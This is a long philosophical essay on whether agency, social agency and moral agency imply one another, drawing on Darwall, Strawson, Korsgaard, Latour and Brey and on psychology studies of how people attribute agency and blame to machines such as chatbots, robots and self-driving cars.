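Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a belief could exist in silicon as well as in a brain. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists usually consider how a system's internal states cause one another, as well as what it outputs. If a model had an internal state that tracked whether a promise existed, affected its plans, and changed when the other person released it from the promise, a functionalist would have much more evidence than matching outputs.

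Keshet could insist that even this state would have no meaning for the model, but he would then need to explain what would give it meaning. He says that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. His most concrete suggestion is *grounding*, the connection between symbols and experience of the world, and he thinks that models that process images or sound have too little of it. If grounding is what's missing, a future robot might acquire it. His argument would then be a reason to deny that present models are moral agents, but it wouldn't show that a system that samples its outputs can never be one.

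#### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists think that people can be free even if everything they do has a cause, provided that the cause works through a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this view but says that models still don't meet the condition, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour.

A statistical process can still be responsive to reasons, because "statistical" describes how the process works, while "responsive to reasons" describes how its results change when the reasons change. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to draft a letter in his sister's name, and it agrees. He then mentions that she doesn't know about the letter and that he will use it to empty her bank account, and the agent refuses. What he added is an excellent reason to refuse, and it changed what the agent did. One refusal proves little, since the words "bank account" may have triggered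 it. But if the agent still refuses when he describes the theft in unfamiliar terms, and agrees when the sister really has asked for his help, it is hard to deny that the process responds to reasons in some sense.

Keshet's other requirement is harder to meet. He says a model may claim that people ought to keep promises and later defend breaking them, without treating either claim as binding. People contradict themselves too, but when a friend points this out, they usually have to give up one of the claims or explain how both can be true. A model can also do this within a conversation, but whether it has committed itself to anything depends on what happens afterwards. A chatbot that starts the next conversation unchanged hasn't committed itself. An AI agent that stored its conclusion and acted on it for months, even when a user urged it not to, would look much more committed. Keshet would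 still say that the agent doesn't regard the conclusion as its own, and behaviour alone won't settle that disagreement.

A language model connected to suitable tools can be a moral agent in Floridi's wide sense. In the strict sense, current models are not moral agents on Himma's, Véliz's, Johnson's or Keshet's conditions, at least if they aren't conscious. The answer is less definite on functional accounts, because the better AI agents may meet much of the requirement for control and some of the requirement for understanding, but their ability to answer for an act over time is still weak.

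### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Developers also take positions on these questions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company hopes that Claude will be a good, wise and virtuous agent and will use ethical judgement in particular situations. It describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and itself as ultimately responsible for Claude.

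These statements are compatible because they concern different things. Hoping that Claude will act with good judgement means hoping that it will have at least the first two capacities of a strict moral agent. The uncertainty about moral status is about whether Claude is a moral patient. The company would still be responsible even if Claude became a moral agent, much as an employer can be responsible for what its staff do.

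The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic is trying to build, but it can't show that the company has succeeded. Anthropic also uses the document to train Claude. If Claude says that it cares about acting well, that training could be why, so the statement is weak evidence that Claude acts for moral reasons.

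## Checking which kind of agency implies which

Agency, social agency and moral agency might each imply either of the other two, which gives six possible inferences to check. One agent that isn't a social agent is enough to refute the inference from agency to social agency, for example. That agent has to lack the capacity to act socially, not just the opportunity. A sailor alone on a desert island has nobody to insult or make promises to, but he is still a social agent because he could do both if a ship arrived.

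### Agents that address nobody

A robot vacuum cleaner maps and cleans a room without addressing anybody. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent, as long as people keep its limits in mind. If they are right, something can be an agent without being a social agent.

The example works only if the machine is silent. Some vacuum cleaners announce that they are stuck, which amounts to asking the owner for help. Under Jackson and Williams's definition, this request imposes on her, so if she regards the machine as an agent, it is also a very limited social agent. Castelfranchi would not count it as one unless it had a goal about what she knows.

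People who accept the enactive test don't count vacuum cleaners as agents, but they can use a bacterium swimming towards sugar as an example of an agent that isn't social. A counterexample is harder to find for people who require agents to act for reasons, because the creatures that most clearly do so can also talk to each other. Still, Davidson's analysis doesn't refer to other people. Someone can want fresh air and believe that opening a window will provide it without thinking about anyone else's mind. Only a definition like Wooldridge and Jennings's, which makes social ability part of agency, guarantees that every agent is social.

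The vacuum cleaner and the bacterium also show that an agent needn't be a moral agent, since neither can recognise a moral reason.

### Social agents that can't answer for what they do

A dog that begs from the person looking at it acts towards her, but nobody can ask it to justify taking food from the baby's plate. Anyone who thinks social action requires a concept of belief will reply that the dog isn't a social agent.

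A young toddler is a safer example of social agency without moral agency. She points at a biscuit, looks at her father to see whether he has noticed, and points again if he hasn't. She is asking him for something, but she can't yet consider whether it would be fair to take the last one.

The child's age matters because moral agency develops gradually. In *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, Vaish and Tomasello cite Jean Piaget's claim that children under 8 or 9 judge right and wrong only out of respect for authority, and so aren't yet autonomous moral agents. If Piaget was right, a six-year-old who can negotiate her bedtime, tease her brother and keep a secret is a skilled social agent but not a moral one. But Vaish and Tomasello point out that he studied only the judgements children could put into words, and a child may see that something is unfair before she can say why.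 The counterexample holds even if Piaget's age limit is wrong, as long as there is some age at which a child can ask for things but can't yet be held responsible for what she does.

### Speed bumps and seat belts

Some philosophers of technology appear to deny that a moral agent must be an agent in the ordinary sense, because they extend moral agency to everyday objects. Brey describes several versions of this view. Bruno Latour points out that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule against driving fast on a residential street. He calls an object a moral agent if its design carries a "program of action" that enforces a moral rule.

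Latour also denies that people act alone. A driver fastens her seat belt partly because engineers put a flashing light on the dashboard and the police check. He credits her good behaviour to this whole network. Peter-Paul Verbeek also spreads moral agency over people and things, but he rejects Latour's claim that the two are on an equal footing.

Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson distinguish a speed bump from a pothole. Both slow cars down, but designers made the speed bump to do this, so its effect can be explained by a reason as well as a cause. They conclude that the speed bump, unlike the pothole, is a moral agent. They hold people, above all its designers, responsible for what the speed bump does.

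None of these examples is a moral agent without also being an agent. Latour, Powers and Johnson call the speed bump an agent as well as a moral agent, so they have widened both terms. If an agent has to pursue something, the speed bump is neither an agent nor a moral agent, because the goal of slowing cars belongs to the people who installed it. Brey uses John Searle's term "derived intentionality" for a purpose that an object gets from people. He notes that it would be false to say that the car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to.

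Brey judges a concept by what it highlights and what it obscures. He agrees with Latour that philosophers have neglected the moral role of objects. For example, a computer network that gives some users extra bandwidth at random is less just than one that treats everyone equally, even if it doesn't affect how anyone behaves. But he thinks calling objects moral agents obscures an important difference. People can argue with a police officer about whether a speed limit is fair, but they can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

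Brey's alternative term, "moral factor", covers anything, including a person, that helps bring about a morally significant outcome or influences moral behaviour. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in road safety, a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental positive one, and oil deliberately poured on the road is an intentional negative one. An investigator can list all the factors behind a crash without deciding which of them are agents. Brey says that an investigator who then assigns responsibility will assign it only to human beings.

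A defender of Latour could answer that the network as a whole is the moral agent. Some groups, such as companies, may be moral agents even though many of their parts aren't. But a company has procedures for making decisions and carrying them out, while the driver, the dashboard light, the engineers and the police have no such procedures in common. Together they explain why she wore the seat belt, but that doesn't make them a single agent.

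Talking toys and other things that Jackson and Williams call social actors pose a similar challenge to the inference from social agency to agency. They are counterexamples only for someone who also calls them social agents.

### Resentment and accountability

It is harder to decide whether a moral agent must also be a social agent. One argument that it must uses the strict sense of "moral agent", in which others can appropriately hold the agent responsible. Answering for an action means defending it or admitting that it was wrong, and both are social acts. But this argument assumes that answering to others is an essential part of morality, which is also disputed.

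Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, approaches responsibility through feelings such as resentment and gratitude. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt far more. Strawson calls such feelings "reactive attitudes", because they are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show each other.

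Strawson distinguishes two ways of excusing someone. A friend who says "He was pushed" means the man wasn't to blame for this injury, but the friend still treats him as a responsible person. Someone who says "He's only a child" means resentment isn't the right response to him in general. People then tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude* and think about how to manage, train or avoid him. They can fight him or talk to him, but they can't quarrel or reason with him.

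Strawson thinks that to see someone as morally responsible is to see him as someone from whom others can demand some goodwill. People normally make this demand for themselves and for others, and feel guilty when they fail to meet it. Strawson finds it barely conceivable that someone could be a "moral solipsist", who resents injuries to himself and feels guilty about injuring others but is never indignant when one stranger injures another. On this view, a being that couldn't take part in any relationships wouldn't be a member of the moral community.

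However, Strawson's argument is about human beings. He says that these attitudes have common roots in human nature, and that a being with only some of them would be far below or far above our common humanity. He doesn't show that such a being is impossible, so a creature with a different nature might be a moral agent without being a social one.

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, makes a stronger claim about what moral concepts mean. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. She could make him notice her pain, perhaps by wincing. Her pain gives him a reason to move, but anyone able to relieve it would have the same reason. Or she could demand that he get off. He can accept her demand as a reason only if he accepts that she has the authority to make it, and he must then also accept that she may complain if he stays. Darwall calls this a *second-personal reason*,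 because it depends on what one person can demand of another.

Darwall also considers a man who never steps on anyone's feet and treats the rule against doing so as the weightiest possible reason, but denies that he is accountable to anyone for keeping it, even to God. Darwall argues that this man can't consistently think he is morally obligated to keep the rule, because moral obligations are what members of the moral community have the authority to demand. People also ought not to contradict themselves, but a stranger normally has no right to demand logical consistency from them unless they are trying to work something out together.

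Darwall concludes that even the concept of a moral agent is second-personal. If so, a moral agent must be able to respond to a demand as a demand, which is most of what social agency requires. Jackson and Williams note that accepting or refusing a request affects the face of the person who made it. Recognising what someone is demanding also requires a belief about her mind, which is enough for Castelfranchi's weak form of social action. On these definitions, Darwall's account implies that moral agents are social agents. It doesn't imply that they can share plans in Bratman's sense, since someone can respect other people's claims and still be very bad at working with them.

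Fenoglio ties accountability to social practice even more closely. He regards the standing to make commitments as a position that people confer on one another, so he thinks no fact about an isolated system could establish that it has this standing.

One problem with treating moral agency the same way is that a person could lose it without changing at all. Slaveholding societies often refused to hear enslaved people's testimony or to treat their complaints as claims, but enslaved people were still moral agents. Darwall's account avoids this problem because it depends on whether someone is competent to make and answer claims, even if nobody lets her. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, quotes him as saying that even universal disrespect can't destroy the dignity of free and rational persons.

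### The lone reasoner

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Darwall as turning against his Kantian roots, because he denies that the idea of a rational agent is enough by itself to establish the moral law. Korsgaard defends the Kantian position. When a person notices that she is tempted to do something, she can ask whether she should. By answering, she makes a law for herself and is accountable to herself for keeping it. Korsgaard calls this having "a second-personal voice within".

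She discusses an example of Kant's in which a prince threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure he would refuse, but he knows he could, because he knows he ought to. He can know this before anyone demands that he tell the truth.

Korsgaard also objects that Darwall's second-person standpoint seems optional, since someone might never make demands on others or resent anything they do. Darwall concedes that this would be coherent, but he thinks it is psychologically very difficult and notes that even Stalin felt resentment. Korsgaard replies that a person who managed to avoid the second-person standpoint might never discover the reasons Darwall says she has. By contrast, nobody can avoid having to decide what to do.

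However, she agrees that the inner voice by itself shows only that a person owes it to herself to treat others well. To owe it to them, the person also needs Darwall's second-personal reasons. For example, if Ana broke a promise to Ben that she owed only to herself to keep, she could settle the matter by forgiving herself. Ben could be disappointed, but he would have no special right to complain or to forgive her.

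A lone reasoner would be a counterexample only if it were unable to act socially, not just alone. Imagine a conscious, rational being that controls a dam. It keeps the gates shut because it knows that opening them would drown the people in the valley below. If it only lacks a radio, it may still be a social agent, just as a person in a soundproof cell is. So suppose it also doesn't know what a demand, a complaint or an apology is.

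The dam keeper can still see that drowning people would be terrible, and act on that. It seems to meet Himma's two conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowing right from wrong, if it can understand "wrong" without understanding that the villagers would be entitled to complain. Darwall denies that this is possible. If the dam keeper carelessly let the gates open, nobody could usefully demand an explanation from it, because it wouldn't know what they wanted. Someone who defines moral agency by understanding and control alone can therefore treat it as a moral agent that isn't a social agent. The usual strict sense also requires moral agents to answer to others, which rules out this counterexample and supports the inference from moral agency to social agency.

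### Developing moral agency and having it

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Tomasello gives an evolutionary reason to connect morality with social life. He distinguishes four types of agency that appeared in turn among our ancestors. Early vertebrates could pursue goals, early mammals had intentional agency, early apes had rational agency, and early humans were the first to share agency with one another. Penguin Random House's page for the book calls the human stage "socially normative agency". On this account, our ancestors could pursue goals and make rational decisions long before they guided themselves by shared norms.

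Children's development fits this picture. Tomasello (2019) argues that the human sense of obligation is closely connected with forming a "we" with a partner. At first, children show this sense only in joint activities. For instance, a child may feel she has to keep holding her end of a blanket while she and a friend build a den, at an age when she doesn't yet feel any similar duty to a child she isn't playing with.

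This is evidence about how people become moral agents, and it doesn't show that they have to remain social agents to be moral ones. Most people learn arithmetic from somebody else, but they can add up a bill alone. In principle, moral agency might not require a social past either. If someone could assemble a perfect copy of an adult, the copy would know that it is wrong to betray a friend, although it had never had one. But the copy would also know how to apologise, so it isn't an example of moral agency without social agency.

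Tomasello's account offers some support for a lasting connection, because he says the shared "we" regulates the partners' efforts as well as directing them. A person who feels obliged to finish her share may be responding to a demand that she and her partner make on themselves together. This fits Darwall's view of human obligation well, but it doesn't rule out that some other kind of being could come to understand moral reasons differently. A language model, for example, learns moral language from what people have written, without first having to cooperate with anyone. Tomasello's findings can't establish whether this gives it any moral understanding.

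### Psychopathy and autism

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, compares people with psychopathy and autistic people to find out what moral agency depends on. People with psychopathy seem indifferent to morality, and a common explanation is that they lack empathy. Researchers have claimed that autistic people also lack empathy, but it is far from clear that they are indifferent to morality. Kennett argues that the way autistic people think about moral questions supports a Kantian account of moral agency, based on reason and duty, over one inspired by David Hume, which gives feelings for others the central role. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* cites much evidence that at least many autistic people have moral understanding and that others rightly treat them as accountable.

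The blog Critical Neurodiversity (2020) disputes the assumption that autistic people lack moral empathy. It argues that the difficulty may be mutual, because people who aren't autistic often fail to empathise with autistic people, which may limit their own moral agency when they deal with autistic people. If the blog is right, Kennett's case against Hume is weaker, because a difference in empathy might explain the moral difference between autistic people and psychopaths.

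Regardless of who has empathy, social ease is a poor guide to moral agency. Someone may find small talk exhausting and miss hints but still be scrupulous about keeping promises.

This doesn't show that a moral agent can lack social agency. Autistic people are social agents on every test considered here. They thank people, criticise them and ask them for favours, all of which affect people's face. They try to change what others believe, and they make plans with others and do their part. A person who misses a hint can ask what the speaker meant, which is a social act.

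Psychopathy is more useful for testing the opposite inference. Wonderly writes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that people with psychopathy typically do at least as well as average on intelligence tests, and that many are skilled at manipulating others. A manipulator has goals about other people's minds, so he is a social agent in Castelfranchi's strong sense. Wonderly adds that theorists tend to agree that people with psychopathy can't competently recognise or respond to moral reasons. If they are right, some adults are very capable social agents but not moral agents in the strict sense. This would be a better counterexample than the toddler, because nobody could say that these adults will grow into moral agency. It is also less certain, because it requires that they can't respond to moral reasons, not just that they often don't care to.

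### Driverless cars and Kismet

Jackson and Williams argue that moral agency and social agency are independent, and they give an example of a machine with each one but not the other. Their "asocial moral agent" is a self-driving car. If it learns from road conditions and its passengers' preferences, it is an agent from a passenger's point of view. People also debate whether such a car should hit a school bus to save its own passenger, and Jackson and Williams take this as a sign that people ascribe moral agency to it. But the car hardly communicates, apart from legally required turn signals. Other drivers might start to copy its following distance, but Jackson and Williams don't count this influence as social, because it is incidental to the driving.

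Their "amoral social agent" is Kismet, an expressive robot that can greet a person with a happy noise or threaten her face by looking disgusted. Kismet can do almost nothing except communicate, so they think it can do little or nothing that is morally significant.

The argument uses Floridi and Sanders's wide sense of moral agency, so it can't show that moral agency in the strict sense is independent of social agency. The school bus debate makes this easy to miss because people who ask what the car should do are asking about moral reasoning, which only the strict sense requires. Asking the question also doesn't show that the car can reason about it. In the wide sense, the car is a moral agent if it is an agent and can run somebody over.

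Jackson and Williams also describe both machines as users perceive them, which suits their study of how people interact with robots. But a passenger's impression that her car weighs up lives isn't evidence that it does. Someone who knows its program might find that it brakes for any large obstacle and can't tell a school bus from a lorry.

The car is still a reasonable example of something that is a moral agent in the wide sense but not a social agent, as long as it doesn't sound its horn at anyone. A program that controls an insulin pump is a clearer example, because it can save or kill a patient without addressing her.

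Kismet is a much weaker example, because an insult can be a harm. Strawson points out that the injury in an insult or deliberate rudeness lies mainly or entirely in the attitude it shows. If Kismet looks disgusted whenever a shy visitor speaks, and she goes home humiliated, Kismet has hurt her without touching her. Jackson and Williams themselves describe threatening and affirming face as the social counterparts of doing harm and good.

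They could reply that Kismet has no attitude towards the visitor, so it hasn't insulted her. That is true at the developer's level, but at that level Kismet isn't an agent on their account, and so isn't a social agent either. At the user's level, where Kismet may be a social agent, the visitor sees what looks like contempt and suffers from it. So there is no level at which Kismet is both a social agent and incapable of harm.

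More generally, if an insult is a harm, every agent that can insult someone is a moral agent in the wide sense. This probably includes almost all social agents. An exception would be a program that could only ask people the time, which would impose on them slightly, but it is hard to call that a harm.

Whether social agency implies moral agency, or the reverse, therefore depends on the sense of "moral agent". In the wide sense, a social agent is almost always a moral agent too, but an insulin program can be a moral agent without being a social one. In the strict sense, a moral agent probably has to be a social agent, but a toddler can be a social agent without being a moral one.

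### Verdicts on the cases

Companies count as social agents on most of the tests. A bank that turns down a loan threatens the applicant's face, and its advertisements are meant to change what people believe. On List's account the bank itself can have this goal, but Velasquez would say that only its managers have it.

The table lists the verdicts on the seven original cases, then on the three machines and objects discussed above. The vacuum cleaner and the car are silent ones.

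| Case | Agent? | Social agent? | Moral agent, strict sense? | Moral agent, wide sense (Floridi)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No (Floridi, if the observer sees the temperature); yes on a generous reading of List | No (Castelfranchi) | No (Himma) | No, if the observer sees the temperature |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes, of a limited kind (Chai and Railton); no (enactive test) | No (Jackson and Williams; Castelfranchi) | No (Himma) | Yes, if it can trip someone up |
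| Dog | Yes (Himma; enactive test) | Yes (Jackson and Williams); yes if it wants someone's attention (Castelfranchi) | No (Himma); at most a moral subject (Rowlands) | Yes |
| Toddler | Yes (List; enactive test) | Yes (Jackson and Williams); yes if she wants someone's attention (Castelfranchi) | Only in part (Himma) | Yes |
| Company | Yes (List) | Yes (Jackson and Williams); yes if its procedures can give it goals (Castelfranchi) | Yes if well organised (List and Pettit); no (Velasquez) | Yes |
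| Chatbot | No (enactive test); doubtful (Floridi) | Yes for a user who regards it as an agent (Jackson and Williams); depends on whether it has goals (Castelfranchi) | No (Keshet; also Himma, if it isn't conscious) | Yes, if it is an agent, since it can insult people |
| AI agent | Yes, to a considerable degree (Chai and Railton); no (enactive test) | Yes at the user's level (Jackson and Williams); yes if its states count as beliefs and goals (Castelfranchi) | No (Keshet; also Himma, if it isn't conscious); undecided on functional accounts | Yes |
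| Self-driving car | Yes at the passenger's level (Jackson and Williams) | No (Jackson and Williams) | No (Himma, if it isn't conscious) | Yes |
| Kismet | Yes at the user's level, if its behaviour adapts (Jackson and Williams) | Yes on the same condition (Jackson and Williams) | No (Himma, if it isn't conscious) | Yes, if it is an agent and an insult is a harm |
| Speed bump | No (Brey); yes (Latour; Powers and Johnson) | No (Castelfranchi) | No, only a moral factor (Brey) | No, because it isn't an agent on Floridi's test |

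## Why people infer one kind of agency from another

Someone who accepts all these verdicts may still feel that a chatbot ought to be ashamed when it insults her. She is then treating it as a moral agent, although it is at most a social one. Psychologists have studied how readily people make such inferences, first with moving shapes and desktop computers and more recently with robots and chatbots.

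### A cardboard bully

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, describe a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard, moved slightly between exposures. In the first experiment, 34 female undergraduates watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The others described living beings, mostly people, and 19 of them told a connected story.

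The experimenters told a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar. Half said that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman, and 33 said that the disc went into the "house" for protection or out of fear. Because the questions asked what kind of person each shape was, the answers are mainly useful for showing what viewers add once they accept that something is an agent. Chasing somebody is a social act, and "bully" is a moral criticism as well as a description. Viewers made this criticism even when they thought the other two shapes had started the fight by teasing the large triangle.

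A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him. The particular movements therefore affected the stories people saw in the film.

Heider and Simmel didn't ask whether anyone believed that the triangle had a mind. Viewers may have been speaking as people do when they call a cartoon cat cruel. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Describing movements in terms of purposes can be convenient even when it isn't literally true.

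One explanation for the habit is Justin Barrett's proposal, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device". It would have been safer to mistake a bush in the wind for a predator, which wastes a little time, than to miss a real predator, which could be fatal. This could explain why people see too many agents, but not why they see them as blameworthy, since an animal that only needs to escape from predators gains nothing by blaming them.

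Language can strengthen the impression. The same review uses the term "ELIZA effect", after an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, for reading more understanding into a program than its workings justify. It also suggests that grammar encourages this, since a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program the same role as a human speaker. People who have only received coherent replies from other people are likely to infer a person behind the words, and may then assume that this person can feel remorse.

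### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people automatically treat computers as social actors. One of their best-known experiments relied on an ordinary habit of politeness, that people give kinder evaluations to someone who asks about his own performance than to a third party. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure and repeats it. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".)

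A computer gave each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew. It then gave a 12-question test, told every student that 8 answers were right, and praised its own teaching. The student then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The program called itself "this computer", never "I", and had no voice or face.

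| Study | Participants compared | Average rating, same computer | Average rating, different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues, 1994 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar, 2022 data | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original students seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, but Heyselaar's weren't. Her sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and would almost certainly have shown one as large as the original, but it could have missed a small one.

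Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. She cites later studies that found the effect with a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, and others that didn't find it with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. The 2003 study doesn't fit this pattern well, because a chatbot was hardly an everyday object then. Her own result also has other possible explanations. The 1994 difference may have been partly luck, since each group had only ten people. Heyselaar also suggests that students who are used to cloud services may have assumed the two machines shared their data and so been polite to both.

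A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51, who are roughly the generation of the students Nass tested. If this holds up, the age of the technology can't be the whole explanation, because desktop computers are equally old for everyone. What people were used to when they first used computers may matter more.

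The politeness experiment is only part of the case for the theory. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* lists other findings, including that people prefer computers that flatter them, and that they like a computer more if it praises other computers than if it praises itself. Heyselaar didn't repeat those experiments or test chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts her result for desktops but expects people to respond socially to language models, which are newer and give stronger social cues. That expectation is reasonable, but it needs testing because her result shows that a social response to one machine in one decade may not carry over to another.

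Even the original result was only about social behaviour. A student who softens her criticism of a computer treats it as if it could lose face, but she doesn't have to believe it could have chosen to teach her better.

### Treating and believing

People can also treat a machine as an agent yet deny it when asked. Takayama's *Perspectives on agency* (2011) distinguishes how something seems during an interaction from what a person concludes on reflection afterwards. In her example, a PR2 robot brought a bottle of beer to Jon, who had helped develop the code it was running. He knew how the robot worked, but she thinks it could still seem very much like an agent while it was handing him the drink.

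She also describes experiments by Susan Johnson with a fuzzy object about the size of a beach ball, which could move, beep and flash lights. Adults said it wasn't a true agent, yet they followed its "gaze" when it turned. This happened only if the object responded to what a person did as well as moving.

Daniel Levin and his colleagues, whose theory Jackson and Williams summarise, describe the opposite order. They argue that people at first distinguish sharply between human and non-human agency, and treat the two as alike only after further thought, for example when a robot does something unexpected. The two accounts may concern different responses. People follow a gaze without deliberating, whereas Levin's research has focused on how they predict what a machine will do next. Either way, measuring only a person's behaviour can give the opposite result from measuring only their stated beliefs.

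People's response to a robot can change within seconds. *When a Robot Comes to Life* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2022) analyses one minute of video in which a family plays with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot. The family had already scanned the face of a visitor called Niklas and typed in his name. Cozmo rolled towards him and said "Niklas", and he answered "yeah, hello". By the end of the minute, they were testing the robot and inspecting it as an object. A single episode can't show how often this happens, but it shows that people can greet something without having a settled view of what it is.

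Many people never adopt such a view. Takayama cites a study in which seven of 14 Roomba vacuum cleaner owners formed no social relationship with the machine. In another study, 572 of 760 messages about Roombas expressed no intimacy towards them. She also mentions owners who worry about what their Roomba might choke on, but they don't seem typical.

### How planning and morality became one factor

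Questionnaire results can make the three kinds of agency look like one even if the respondents distinguish between them. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) ran an online survey about 13 characters, including a frog, a dog, a baby, a woman, God and the robot Kismet, for *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Respondents compared two characters at a time and judged which was more capable of something, such as feeling pain or making plans. The survey covered 18 such capacities, and the analysis used 2,399 completed questionnaires.

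Gray and colleagues then used a statistical method that groups capacities whose scores rise and fall together from one character to the next. It produced two groups. They named one "experience", which includes hunger, fear and pain, and the other "agency". The number that ties a capacity to a group is its *loading*, and a loading near 1 means a very close tie. These four capacities all belong to the "agency" group:

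| Capacity | What respondents judged | Loading on "agency" | Closest term in the usage here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Making plans and working towards a goal | 0.82 | Agency |
| Communication | Conveying thoughts or feelings to others | 0.74 | Social agency |
| Emotion recognition | Understanding how others are feeling | 0.83 | Social agency |
| Morality | Telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing | 0.93 | Moral agency, strict sense |

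Self-control had the highest loading, at 0.97. Morality loads more heavily on this factor than planning does, so a high "agency" score can't be taken to mean that people think something pursues goals. If a researcher reports that people see a lot of agency in a robot, readers may assume those people were impressed by its planning, when many of them thought it was well behaved.

The result doesn't show that people think planning and morality are the same thing. The method only detects which capacities go together across the characters in the survey, and a different set of characters could separate them. Suppose people give these scores out of 10, which are invented:

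| Character | Planning | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 3 | 2 |
| Five-year-old | 5 | 5 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 |
| Ruthless swindler | 10 | 1 |

Across the first four characters, the correlation between planning and morality is almost 1, so the method would group the two together. Adding the swindler lowers the correlation to about 0.55. The raters understood the difference between planning and morality all along, but they had no opportunity to show it when scoring the first four characters.

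Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) make a related objection in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*. They argue that experience and agency may describe how people see differences between kinds of beings, and that it is premature to treat them as the two basic parts of mental life. When they asked people about 40 capacities, they found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind, and no separate group for agency.

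Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found that the "agency" factor splits when people rate more capacities. In his first study, 148 students each rated one character on 28 capacities. One group of capacities combined moral capacities with deliberating, choosing and planning, while another combined perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. This is an improvement on a single agency factor, but it still groups planning with morality.

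Moral and social capacities separated in only one of Malle's conditions, in which 159 people said what they would want a home or military robot to be able to do. The question may explain the difference. Someone asked to describe an adult has little reason to separate understanding other people from judging them, but someone choosing a robot for her kitchen may well want it to understand people without judging them.

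### Scales of perceived agency

Later researchers have built scales specifically for machines. In 2019, Jaime Banks published a ten-item scale for perceived moral agency, described in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024). The *morality* items measure whether a machine seems to reason about right and wrong or have a feeling for it, and the *dependency* items measure how much it seems to rely on its programming or on human control. A high dependency score indicates less perceived agency.

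Banks defines the scale as measuring people's attribution of agency or morality to a machine, "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality". Readers can easily forget this when a paper reports that one robot "had more moral agency" than another. Statistical checks can show that a scale measures an attribution consistently, but not that the attribution is correct. If a researcher told SnackBot's customers about its hidden operator, their dependency ratings would probably rise at once, although nothing about the robot had changed.

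Greg Trafton and his colleagues published a scale for perceived agency, which the database covers in *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024). They define perceived agency as the impression that a thing's actions come mainly from its own thoughts and feelings rather than from its surroundings. Some items fit this definition well, such as "acts with purpose" and "can create new goals". Others concern whether the thing can communicate with people, show them emotions, and treat them "as if they had a mind", and one concerns how well it would host a dinner party.

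If a scale mixes agency with social skill, an engineer could raise a robot's score by making it chattier, without making it any better at pursuing goals. A program that controls an insulin pump could pursue its goal perfectly and still score badly on the dinner party question. Such a scale will show a connection between agency and social skill whatever people think, so testing whether people infer moral agency from agency requires separate questions about each.

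The University of Kent's *Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence Conference Schedule* (2023) describes a planned experiment that would ask about choice, wrongdoing and blame separately. Participants would read that the wind, an animal, a child, an adult, a robot vacuum cleaner or a more complex AI system knocked over a human being. They would then say whether this merely happened or was a choice, whether whatever knocked the person over did anything morally wrong, whether it was blameworthy, and what capacities it had. A participant could then say that the child chose to do it and that it was wrong, without blaming her as they would the adult.

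### Blaming machines

In a preregistered survey reported in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and objects. Overall, they rated AI systems between inanimate objects and ants on agency, meaning abilities such as planning and acting. Ratings of AI systems' moral agency were higher and more varied. For example, participants held a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

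These people may have used "responsible" mainly to mean "caused the harm", as people do when they call a storm responsible for damage. If they meant it in the strict sense of deserving blame, their answers would be hard to defend, since something that can barely plan or act isn't a good candidate for blame. The comparison with a chimpanzee is also less striking than it sounds, because few people think a chimpanzee is answerable for harm in the way an adult human is.

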